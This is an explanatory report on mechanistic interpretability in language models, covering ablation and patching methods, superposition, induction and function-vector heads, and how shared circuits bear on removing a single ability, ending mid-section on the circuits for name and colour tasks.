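# Shared circuits and features in language models, and what they mean for removing one ability

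## What it means for two tasks to share parts of a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The same network adds numbers, answers science questions and writes code, although its developers built no separate module for any of these tasks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the internal parts of such a network do, have repeatedly found that a part which matters for one task also matters for others. This makes models easier to understand, since a modest number of reusable parts is easier to study than a new mechanism for every task. But it may also make it harder for a developer to remove one ability, perhaps a dangerous one, and keep the rest. How much harder depends on what "sharing" means, and researchers use the word for several different things.

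### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the process in terms that much later work has adopted. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

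Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, mixes what it reads from them according to those weights, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. In the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in", a head at "in" might put most of its weight on "Colosseum" and so bring information about the landmark to the position where the model has to produce the next word. The heads in a layer work independently and in parallel. The MLP block handles each position separately. Each of its neurons computes one number from the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

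A model's components are its heads and whole MLP blocks, and it has far fewer components than neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 234 components (208 heads and 26 MLP blocks) and 239,616 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. All of them read from and write to one narrow stream. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

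Component outputs add up in the stream, so any component can influence any later one. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and possible influences as connections. A circuit is a small set of those nodes, with their connections, that causes a given behaviour. A common example is the sentence "Then, Matthew and Robert had a lot of fun at the school ...", which a competent model finishes with "Matthew". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and its circuit is the set of heads that detect the repeated name and copy the other one.

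Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a circuit claim holds only for the kind of prompt the researchers tried, and that researchers usually don't claim to have found the smallest set of parts that performs the task.

### Switching parts off and swapping them

Researchers find circuits by intervening on parts of a model. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one part's output with something uninformative, and checks whether the model still answers "Rome". Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Zero has no special meaning to the later layers, which have learned to work with this part's ordinary outputs, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over many prompts,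 which is somewhat more principled. Other-input ablation, which many papers call resample ablation, uses the part's output on a different sentence, such as "The Louvre is in".

The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter less than expected. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation. The accuracy losses correlated with those from zero ablation at 0.97 when they ablated whole components, and at 0.80 to 0.86 when they ablated neurons.

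Other-input ablation is a narrower test because it replaces a part's activation with one from another input, so only the differences between the two inputs matter. The Colosseum sentence is in English, concerns a particular landmark and states a location. A part that handles any of these will look important when a researcher sets it to zero. Using an activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while using one from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country. The swap reveals parts that distinguish the two people, but not parts that deal with political leaders in general. A part that two tasks share can therefore show up with one contrast sentence and not with another.

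Other-input ablation is also one direction of a more general method, activation patching. On the Colosseum example, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations, meaning the outputs of all the parts.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one part with the saved value.
3. Compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the undisturbed run.
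4. Repeat for every other part of interest.

If inserting a part's activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run shifts the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carried information the model needed to tell the landmarks apart. This tests whether the part is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, a researcher can insert its activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run and see whether "Rome" comes back.

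The two tests can disagree. If two heads must both work for the model to answer, breaking either one removes the answer, but restoring only one in the Louvre run leaves the output unchanged because the other still carries the wrong landmark. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, gives the rule that an unchanged output means the information was elsewhere, which is wrong in a case like this. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking one has no effect.

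This last situation occurs in real models. When researchers switch off one of the heads that copy the name in the Matthew-and-Robert task, a "backup" head that normally contributes little takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the experimenter saw only the remaining 30%. That's usually enough to detect the part, but removing it may not remove the ability, because the model may have a backup.

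### Estimating every patch at once

Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for each combination of part and sentence pair. The five models in Li and Subramani's main experiments have up to 1,188 components and up to 350,208 neurons, and they used 1,000 examples to find each task's circuit. Patching every neuron exactly could therefore take about 350 million runs for one task in one model.

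Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that replaces the separate runs with a calculation:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the part's activation on the Colosseum sentence and a′ is its activation on the Louvre sentence. M is what the researcher is measuring, such as the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". The last factor is the gradient, the rate at which M changes when a changes slightly. If, for example, a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the Colosseum sentence and 0.5 on the Louvre sentence, and the gradient is 0.3, the estimate is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.3 = −0.45, so the swap should lower M by 0.45. A head's output is a vector, so its estimate is the sum of these products over all the entries. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for the entire model, because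 the forward passes supply all the activations and the backward pass supplies all the gradients.

The formula is a linear approximation around one point, so it can be inaccurate for a neural network, which is nonlinear. The problem is worst in attention. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small nudge changes almost nothing and the gradient is close to zero, even if the full swap would move the head's attention to another token. *AtP* (2024) identifies this failure and a second one, in which large positive and negative effects cancel out. Both make an important part look unimportant. The paper proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly to fix the first, and dropping random pieces of the backward pass to break the cancellation in the second.

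According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error in attribution patching is a second-order term, the first correction for curvature, which a researcher can calculate with modest extra compute. On GPT-2, an older and much-studied model, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the error to four components, which suggests that exact patches on a few components would fix most of it.

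Another remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Li and Subramani did this with five points and also scored the same examples with relevance patching, which changes the rules of the backward pass. The two methods' rankings of components had an average correlation of only 0.36. Circuits found with such methods are therefore estimates, and so is any overlap between the heads in two tasks' circuits.

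### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A neuron is the smallest part that the network's design defines, but it need not be the smallest unit of meaning. For units of meaning, researchers use the term "feature", which in this report is a direction in the model's activations that represents one recognisable property, such as "this text is in French" or "this word names a landmark". In the best-known example, from early word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding that for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as though one direction represented gender and another royalty. On this view, the activations at any moment are a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present.

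Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider several in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then so does an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car", which seems wrong. If only properties that humans understand count, the definition excludes anything a model may have discovered that people have not. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular.

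In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and features in nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other only a little. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most text. A feature for Roman monuments is inactive throughout a page about tax law, so it hardly matters that its direction overlaps slightly with that of a feature for depreciation rules. On the rare occasions when both are present, they interfere slightly, and the network's nonlinear functions can filter out some of that noise. The network can therefore represent far more features than it could with one dimension for each.

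Elhage and colleagues showed the trade by training a small network to squeeze five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The experiments used toy networks with artificial data, and the team wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Still, many sparse features and too little room for them favour superposition in the toy networks, and both conditions seem to hold in a language model's residual stream.

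Superposition would also explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A network that holds more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron, so some neurons have to be polysemantic. Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, while superposition in large models is the leading explanation for them. Researchers also call attention heads polysemantic when they do unrelated jobs on different inputs.

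### Three situations that look like reuse

Suppose a researcher traces circuits for two tasks and finds the same head in both. Switching the head off makes the model worse at both tasks. At least three different situations would produce that result.

*Shared computation.* The head may perform the same operation in both tasks because both need it. For example, finding an earlier word and copying it helps complete the Matthew-and-Robert sentence, and would also help answer a question about the colour of an object already described in the prompt. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) made the leading case for this kind of sharing. It compared these two tasks in GPT-2 Medium and found that their circuits had about 78% of their most important heads in common. In this report, a subskill is a smaller operation that several tasks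 need.

*Shared location.* The two tasks may use different features that happen to sit in the same head, block or neuron. For MLP blocks this is close to inevitable. A block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, and addition could rely on a few hundred of them while a quiz question relies on a different few hundred. Ablating the block would then ruin both tasks without showing whether they share an operation. Looking at single neurons helps, and Li and Subramani found that circuits of neurons overlapped far less across tasks than circuits of components did. But if features lie in superposition, even one neuron can be part of two unrelated features.

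Some parts do general upkeep that any text requires, such as keeping track of word position or turning raw tokens into a form that later layers can use. Elhage and colleagues (2021) also reported hints that some heads and neurons clear old information out of the residual stream to make room. Removing such a part harms every task, including unrelated ones.

Some components shared across tasks may only do upkeep. Li and Subramani traced circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, for six tasks, including two-digit addition, true-or-false logic and science exams. Fourteen MLP blocks and three attention heads appeared in all six circuits. One of the heads put 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, which contains no information about the task. Such a head is called an attention sink. Another head put 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt and picked out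 the digits in addition problems, the true and false values in logic problems and the names in the Matthew-and-Robert task.

That second head may count as shared computation, since "look at the words that matter" is arguably a subskill, but it could equally be doing routine processing that every prompt needs. An attention pattern shows where a head reads, not what it does with the information, and the sample was small, at 16 prompts per task. There is less evidence about the 14 MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that they store general knowledge or adjust information about position, but did not analyse them.

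Contrast sentences don't reliably filter out upkeep, even when both sentences need the same upkeep, as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" do. Li and Subramani scored every component with contrast prompts, and the attention sink was still in all six circuits.

Two tasks can share a computation, a location in the model, or a part that does general upkeep. Only a shared computation is evidence of a shared subskill, and a drop in accuracy on both tasks can't distinguish it from the other two cases. The difference matters a lot to a developer who wants to remove an ability. If the unwanted ability and a valued one run the same computation, deleting it damages both, however precise the tool, so the developer has to look for something that only the unwanted ability uses. If the two abilities merely share a location, a precise enough tool could in principle remove one set of features and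 leave the others intact. If the shared part does upkeep, it is the wrong target, because removing it will damage everything the model can do.

Li and Subramani suggest that editing methods that rewrite whole weight matrices may disturb other behaviours that depend on the same matrices, while methods that adjust single directions in the activations are less likely to do so. Experiments are needed to show whether either kind of method is precise enough to remove one ability while keeping another that shares parts of the model with it.

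## Testing what depends on a shared part: induction heads

Copying an earlier word is probably the best-studied subskill in language models, and researchers have traced it to a pair of attention heads. The later one, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Induction heads are active in many tasks, including the Matthew-and-Robert sentence, and in 2022 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, proposed that they account for most of what a model learns from its prompt. Several teams have since tested that proposal and found that a head can be active in a task that hardly needs it.

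### How the circuit copies a word

Take the sequence "tin owl red cup tin owl red". The words are random, so grammar and meaning don't help to guess the next one, but anyone who notices the repetition will guess "cup". The circuit reaches that answer in three steps:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends, at every position, to the position just before it, and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. Position 4 holds "cup", and now it also carries the information that "red" came before.
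2. The current token, at position 7, is "red". An induction head in a later layer searches the earlier positions for one that carries "red came before", and puts most of its attention on position 4. Researchers call this prefix matching.
3. The induction head copies the token it reads at position 4, which raises the logit for "cup".

The procedure works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. It needs at least two layers, because the induction head can only match information that an earlier layer has written. GPT-2 also seems to have a positional variant, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the first "red" and the induction head attends to the next position.

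To find induction heads, researchers run the model on s random tokens followed by the same tokens again, without the last one. They then compute a prefix-matching score for each head h in each layer l, which Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write as:

PrefixMatching(l, h) = 1/(s − 1) · Σ A(s+i, i+1), summed over i = 1 to s − 1

A(s+i, i+1) is the share of the head's attention at position s+i that goes to position i+1. In the example s is 4, so the sum covers three cases: from the second "tin" to the first "owl", from the second "owl" to the first "red", and from the second "red" to "cup". If these shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head's score is their average, 0.8. A head that puts all its attention on the right position in every case scores 1.

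The score measures only the second step of the circuit. The definition in Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also requires copying, which means the head's output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Heads that match prefixes well usually also copy, but in their models with more than 16 layers, a few such heads lowered the logit of the token they attended to.

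### The claim that induction drives in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the model gets useful information from the text in between, its loss on the later token should be lower. Later papers call this measure the token-loss difference.

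They hypothesized that induction heads, including some that match similar rather than identical tokens, perform the majority of in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm). At 0.4 nats, the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same short window. One-layer models, which can't build the circuit, showed neither the jump nor induction heads.

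To test whether one change caused the other or the two merely coincided, the team altered the architecture. They let each head match on a blend of a position's own token and the one before it, which in effect gives every layer a built-in previous-token head. One-layer models then made the jump too, and two-layer models made it earlier. The team also ablated heads one at a time in small models. In those without MLP blocks, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference.

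The evidence for large models was much weaker. The team had no ablations of its full-scale models and at most 15 snapshots of each one's training, and it rated its case that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models as "medium, correlational". It also named a plausible confound, that the jump in in-context learning might mark the point at which a network learns to chain heads across layers in general. That would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time.

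In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 also tracked the same sentence across English, French and German, attending to the word that came next in meaning even where the word order changed. Another head worked on lists such as "June grape: 1, blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. The same heads are therefore active in copying, translation and a simple form of classification. But the team did not ablate these heads on those tasks, so the examples don't show that removing them would harm translation or classification.

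### Separating induction heads from function-vector heads

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is narrower than a falling loss. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", and check whether the model answers "Lima". Copying alone can't produce this answer, because it isn't in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a rival explanation, function-vector heads. A function-vector head carries a compact signal of which task the examples demonstrate, such as "give the capital". To find such heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt read something like "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris, Peru:". Then they replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. The head's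 function-vector score is the resulting gain:

FV score = f(shuffled prompt, head's output replaced)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y]

Here f(…)[y] is the model's output for the correct answer y. If inserting one head's average output restores the answer "Lima", that head carried information about the task.

They gave every attention head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, an induction score and a function-vector score, and took the top 2% on each. Seven models had no head on both lists, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores are still correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score.

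That correlation can make ablation results misleading. A researcher who removes the 10% of heads with the highest induction scores also removes some of the best function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt first ablated heads this way, using mean ablation, and found that removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. They then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they ablated function-vector heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

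With the rule in place, ablating induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads still did a lot of damage, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. On the token-loss difference, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although this gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 result therefore comes from the choice of measure. Induction heads help a model predict later tokens, but that improvement is weak evidence that the model can pick up a task from examples.

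A drawback of the exclusion rule is that it doesn't show what the heads that score high on both lists do, and ablating those heads caused much of the damage in the first round. Yin and Steinhardt attribute that damage to the loss of the heads' function-vector role, which is reasonable, since function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter a great deal. But a head on both lists could be helping through either mechanism.

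In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the exclusion experiment on models of about 3 billion parameters. They again found that function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. Removing induction heads also did more harm later in the text, as one would expect if they retrieve earlier material.

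Other work has looked for tasks that clearly require induction heads. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. Several of the models gave their highest probability to the word that had followed it in the list. Ablating 100 induction heads greatly reduced that preference, while ablating 100 random heads usually strengthened it. In the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of the next word in the list fell from 0.42% with one induction head removed to 0.018% with 100 removed. Even the higher figure is small, because a list of unrelated words gives a model little reason to expect a repeat.

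The same team also asked two of the models to reproduce lists of 14 letters in order, after showing them examples. Ablating induction heads again hurt performance more than ablating random heads. Reciting a list is close to the definition of induction, so this result confirms what the circuit does but doesn't show that it matters for other kinds of tasks.

### When a high score doesn't mean reliance

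Researchers could skip the ablation if a prefix-matching score showed how much a model relies on induction. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by trying to give models more induction. They mixed snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet preceded about half of the documents, and that share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models saw snippets with the second copy reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

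At 130 million parameters, the models trained with snippets developed induction heads about three layers earlier in the network than the models trained only on natural text. At 500 million parameters, they developed them about two layers earlier. Their few-shot scores hardly changed. On a suite of 19 small tasks, such as changing capitalisation or picking an item from a list, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text was clearly the best of its size.

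Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of heads in each layer by induction score and measured the change in accuracy on that suite. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text lost 19.5% of its accuracy, compared with 14.5% for the model trained with forward copies and 8.7% for the one trained on the mixture. Ablating the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by 4.0%, 2.6% and 4.0%, respectively. The models trained on copying depended less on their strongest copying heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that early training on copying leads the model to use several heads that can replace one another, so no single group is essential.

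Removing random heads raised accuracy by 17% in the smallest model trained on natural text, so the measurements are noisy. At 1 billion parameters, the snippets did not increase induction activity. The model trained on natural text had the earliest and highest peaks, and twice as many heads with positive induction scores as the model trained on forward copies. The separation between induction score and reliance on induction heads is therefore clearest in the two smaller sizes. The losses of 14.5% and 19.5% also look inconsistent with Yin and Steinhardt, who found almost no effect beyond random ablation in larger models. This is probably because Sabry and Belz chose heads by induction score alone, without excluding function-vector heads.

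Other studies have also found mismatches between induction scores and behaviour. Bajaj and colleagues measured a higher average induction score in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B than in Qwen2.5-7B (0.34 against 0.26 for the base versions), but Qwen clearly favoured the next word in the list and Llama hardly did. Kapl and colleagues compared a standard model with one that runs a block of its layers twice in every pass. Both finished training with similar scores for their top induction heads, but when the team ablated larger shares of the induction heads, the looped model lost more few-shot accuracy and more of its token-loss difference. How much a model needs its induction heads depends partly on how it was built and trained, and researchers have to disable parts of the model to measure this.

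### Simple skills inside complex ones

A stronger way to argue that induction matters everywhere is to show that more advanced skills physically contain it. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for three skills in GPT-2 Small: receiving information from the previous token, induction, and in-context learning from examples. It proposes that simple skills sit in early layers, while complex skills reach into later layers and include the simple ones.

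The method looks for paths, or chains of connected parts, rather than single heads. It splits each layer into 29 pieces that add up exactly to the layer's original output, then deletes every connection whose removal leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. It does this for the original text, for an altered text in which the skill has no role, and for the last token alone. The method assigns a path to a skill if, in a large enough share of the samples, the path survives on the original text and disappears on the other two.

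An earlier version, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (2024), reports that 74% of the induction paths also belong to the previous-token skill. For in-context learning, tested on the sentiment of film reviews, 81% of the paths also belong to the previous-token skill and 63% to induction. The control skill, judging whether one number is greater than another, shared 68% of its paths with the previous-token skill but only 13% with induction. Three existing methods for finding circuits gave overlaps between 0.05 and 0.19 for every pair of skills.

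The claim fits how the induction circuit works, since the induction head can't match anything without the previous-token head. But the figures are hard to interpret. The paper lists 325 previous-token paths and 466 induction paths, and 74% of 466 is 345, so the overlap can't be a simple count of identical paths. It may include longer paths that contain a shorter one, in which case several induction paths could match the same previous-token path. Existing methods found little overlap on the same texts, so the result depends heavily on the choice of method.

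The removal experiment is weak evidence for containment. After the induction paths were deleted, the model reproduced its original answer on 0% of both the induction and the previous-token samples, whereas deleting about 500 random paths left 18% to 30% of answers intact. But the pruning had already cut each network down to nearly the minimum that gave the same answer, and deleting only 50 random paths changed the answer in 38% to 54% of cases. Almost any deletion would seriously harm such a network, whether or not one skill contained the other.

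Even a perfect map of overlaps in a finished model could show that in-context learning uses induction paths in GPT-2 Small without showing that a model needs induction to learn from examples at all. The choice of film reviews also matters because they have only a couple of possible labels, so the right answer usually appears among the examples. This makes copying more useful than it is for naming capitals, as in "Peru: Lima".

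### Training a model that rarely learns to copy

Şahin and colleagues addressed that question by changing the training. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and the other with a method they call HAPAX. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

A language model learns by reducing its loss on each token. HAPAX removes a token from the loss if an induction head could have predicted it, meaning that the token and the one before it form a pair that already appeared in the text. If a story contains "Mr Dursley" twice, the second "Dursley" doesn't count toward the loss, though the model still reads it and can use it to predict later tokens. A repeated token still counts if it follows a different token, because induction couldn't have predicted it. The rule masked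 13.2 billion tokens, or 31.7% of the total.

The team tested copying by showing each model a sequence of 25 random tokens twice and asking it to predict the last token of the repeat. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Induction developed gradually in the HAPAX model.

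HAPAX could still do few-shot learning. It was tested on 34 abstractive tasks, whose answers have to come from the model's own knowledge, such as naming a capital city. With five examples in each prompt, HAPAX averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of the tasks have few possible answers, so the correct answer often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can score by copying it. When the correct answer was kept out of the examples, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for each group of tasks.

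| Group (number of tasks) | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The sentence-level tasks account for much of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. The ordinary model scored 39.2% on them with ordinary prompts but only 4.7% when the examples didn't include the answer, so most of its success seems to have come from repeating a label it had just seen. HAPAX scored 9.4% with ordinary prompts, far below the ordinary model, on tasks where copying a label is a good strategy.

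HAPAX also did *better* when the answer was kept out of the examples, which is odd if the model has merely had less practice at copying. The masking rule could explain this. If "Mr Dursley" has appeared and the next "Mr" comes before "Potter", then "Potter" counts towards the loss. Whenever a scored token follows a word seen earlier, it differs from everything that followed that word before, so copying there would always be wrong. The training therefore taught the model to avoid copying, as well as giving it less reason to learn how. The behaviour of the model's heads is consistent with this: of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the score of the correct token, against two in the ordinary model. Keeping the answer out of the examples favours such a model, so its lead of 22.1% over 15.1% probably overstates its skill at learning from examples. The near tie with ordinary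 prompts is more reliable evidence of that skill.

HAPAX's training also made it worse than the ordinary model at nearly all the tasks whose answer has to come from the prompt, such as picking out the first word of a list. After 5,000 steps, its loss on ordinary text was 3.76, against 2.67 for the ordinary model, so on a geometric average it gave the correct token about a third of the probability that the ordinary model did. The extra loss was on repeated text. On tokens that copying could not predict, HAPAX had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary model.

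To test whether HAPAX copied badly simply because it had lost almost a third of its training signal, the team trained a third model for 5,000 steps, masking the same number of tokens in each text but choosing them at random. This model copied correctly 93.5% of the time, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX, and its loss was 2.70. HAPAX therefore copied badly because of which tokens were masked, not how many. The team did not run this control to the end of training because of the cost.

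A harsher version of HAPAX also masked near repeats, such as "National" with and without a leading space. This removed 52.5% of the tokens and cut copying by 89%. With ordinary prompts, the harsher version did worse than the ordinary model on 17 of the 24 tasks with a statistically significant difference. When the answer was kept out of the prompt, it did better on 16 of 26. Its losses may come from the reduced copying or from the missing text, and this version had no random control to separate the two.

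The main comparison rests on one training run for each method. Two further runs with other seeds showed similar trends, as did a larger pair of models at 2.8 billion parameters. Accuracy was low throughout, at 4% to 6% on translation, so the result may not carry over to the harder tasks that larger models can do with a prompt. Within those limits, the result is strong evidence that learning from examples doesn't have to develop from induction heads.

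The HAPAX experiment also bears on Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture that induction might be a stepping stone to function-vector heads. In the models whose training they could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had earlier scored high for induction, and no head changed in the other direction. They also considered that the heads might be polysemantic and do both jobs. In the HAPAX model, function-vector heads still formed and still mattered for the abstractive tasks, so they evidently don't need a large population of strong induction heads. But HAPAX did keep one strong induction head and some weaker ones, so the experiment can't rule out that a little induction helps.

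### Cutting out a subskill and never learning it

Ablation shows what a trained network loses when one part is removed after all the others have learned to work with it, while HAPAX shows what a network can learn when training does little to encourage that part. Suppose a model answers some kind of question by copying because copying is easiest. Ablating its induction heads would ruin those answers, even if another network could have learned to answer the same questions without them. The damage from an ablation is therefore specific to one network, and it can overstate how much the task depends on the subskill.

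An ablation can also understate how much a task depends on a part if the model has backups, like the one in the Matthew-and-Robert task. That is probably why Sabry and Belz's models trained on copying snippets lost less performance when their top induction heads were ablated.

The HAPAX result shows that most of the abstractive few-shot tasks don't inherently need copying. If a method for removing copying destroys performance on those tasks, the cause is therefore the particular network or the method. But a developer who wants to remove an ability usually has only the finished network, which is where unlearning methods start, and the result doesn't show that copying could be removed from that network while keeping everything else.

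Training without a subskill doesn't remove it cleanly either. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model copied correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. By the end of training the gap had narrowed to the 66% figure, even though training never rewarded copying. Şahin and colleagues think previous-token heads may be responsible, because a model also needs them for other tasks, such as joining fragments of a word. To test this, they took a layer with previous-token heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted its output into a network with random, untrained weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained network rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but it means that one half of the induction circuit is enough to make some later heads start matching prefixes without any training. To keep copying out entirely, a developer might also have to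 suppress previous-token heads, which would harm every task that uses them.

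## Tracing two tasks to a common circuit

Two kinds of attention head are enough for induction, but most tasks need a longer chain of steps. Two tasks could share most of that chain. Merullo and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap in GPT-2 Medium by tracing the circuits for two tasks and comparing them head by head.

One task is indirect object identification, in which the model finishes the Matthew-and-Robert sentence. The other, Colored Objects, comes from a public collection of tests for language models. A typical prompt lists "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" on a table and then asks "What color is the pencil?" A solved example about another table comes first, so that the model answers with a colour. In both tasks the model has to copy the right answer from a short list in the prompt, although the prompts look unrelated. The team chose Colored Objects because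 of this similarity, so the pair is a favourable case for finding a shared circuit.

GPT-2 Medium gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in all 1,000 sentences about names. On 1,000 colour questions, it always answered with one of the three colours on the table, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

### Path patching

Activation patching can show that a head in layer 9 affects the answer without showing how. The head might raise the score of the right word directly, or it might change what a head in layer 15 attends to. Path patching separates these routes by letting a change reach only chosen later parts. To measure how one head (the sender) affects certain later heads (the receivers), a researcher runs the model four times:

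1. Run it on the original sentence, in which Robert gives the ring, and save every part's output.
2. Run it on an altered sentence, in which Matthew gives the ring and the right answer is "Robert", and save every part's output.
3. Run the original sentence again, inserting the sender's output from the altered run. Hold all the later heads at their original values, except the receivers, which recompute theirs. Save what the receivers produce.
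4. Run the original sentence once more, inserting only the receivers' new outputs, and measure how far the lead of "Matthew" over "Robert" shrinks.

Merullo and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. They first found the attention heads that directly affect the output scores, then looked for the earlier heads that influence those, and so on.

An attention head has three kinds of input, and path patching can target each separately. The query describes what to look for from the current position, the keys describe what each position contains that can match the query, and the values hold the information the head passes on. An earlier head can change where a later head attends by changing its queries, or what it passes on by changing its values.

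The team let the MLP blocks recompute freely in every run, following the original 2022 study of the name task. An effect that appears to go directly from one head to another may therefore pass through MLP blocks between them, and the resulting circuits consist almost entirely of attention heads.

### The circuits for names and colours

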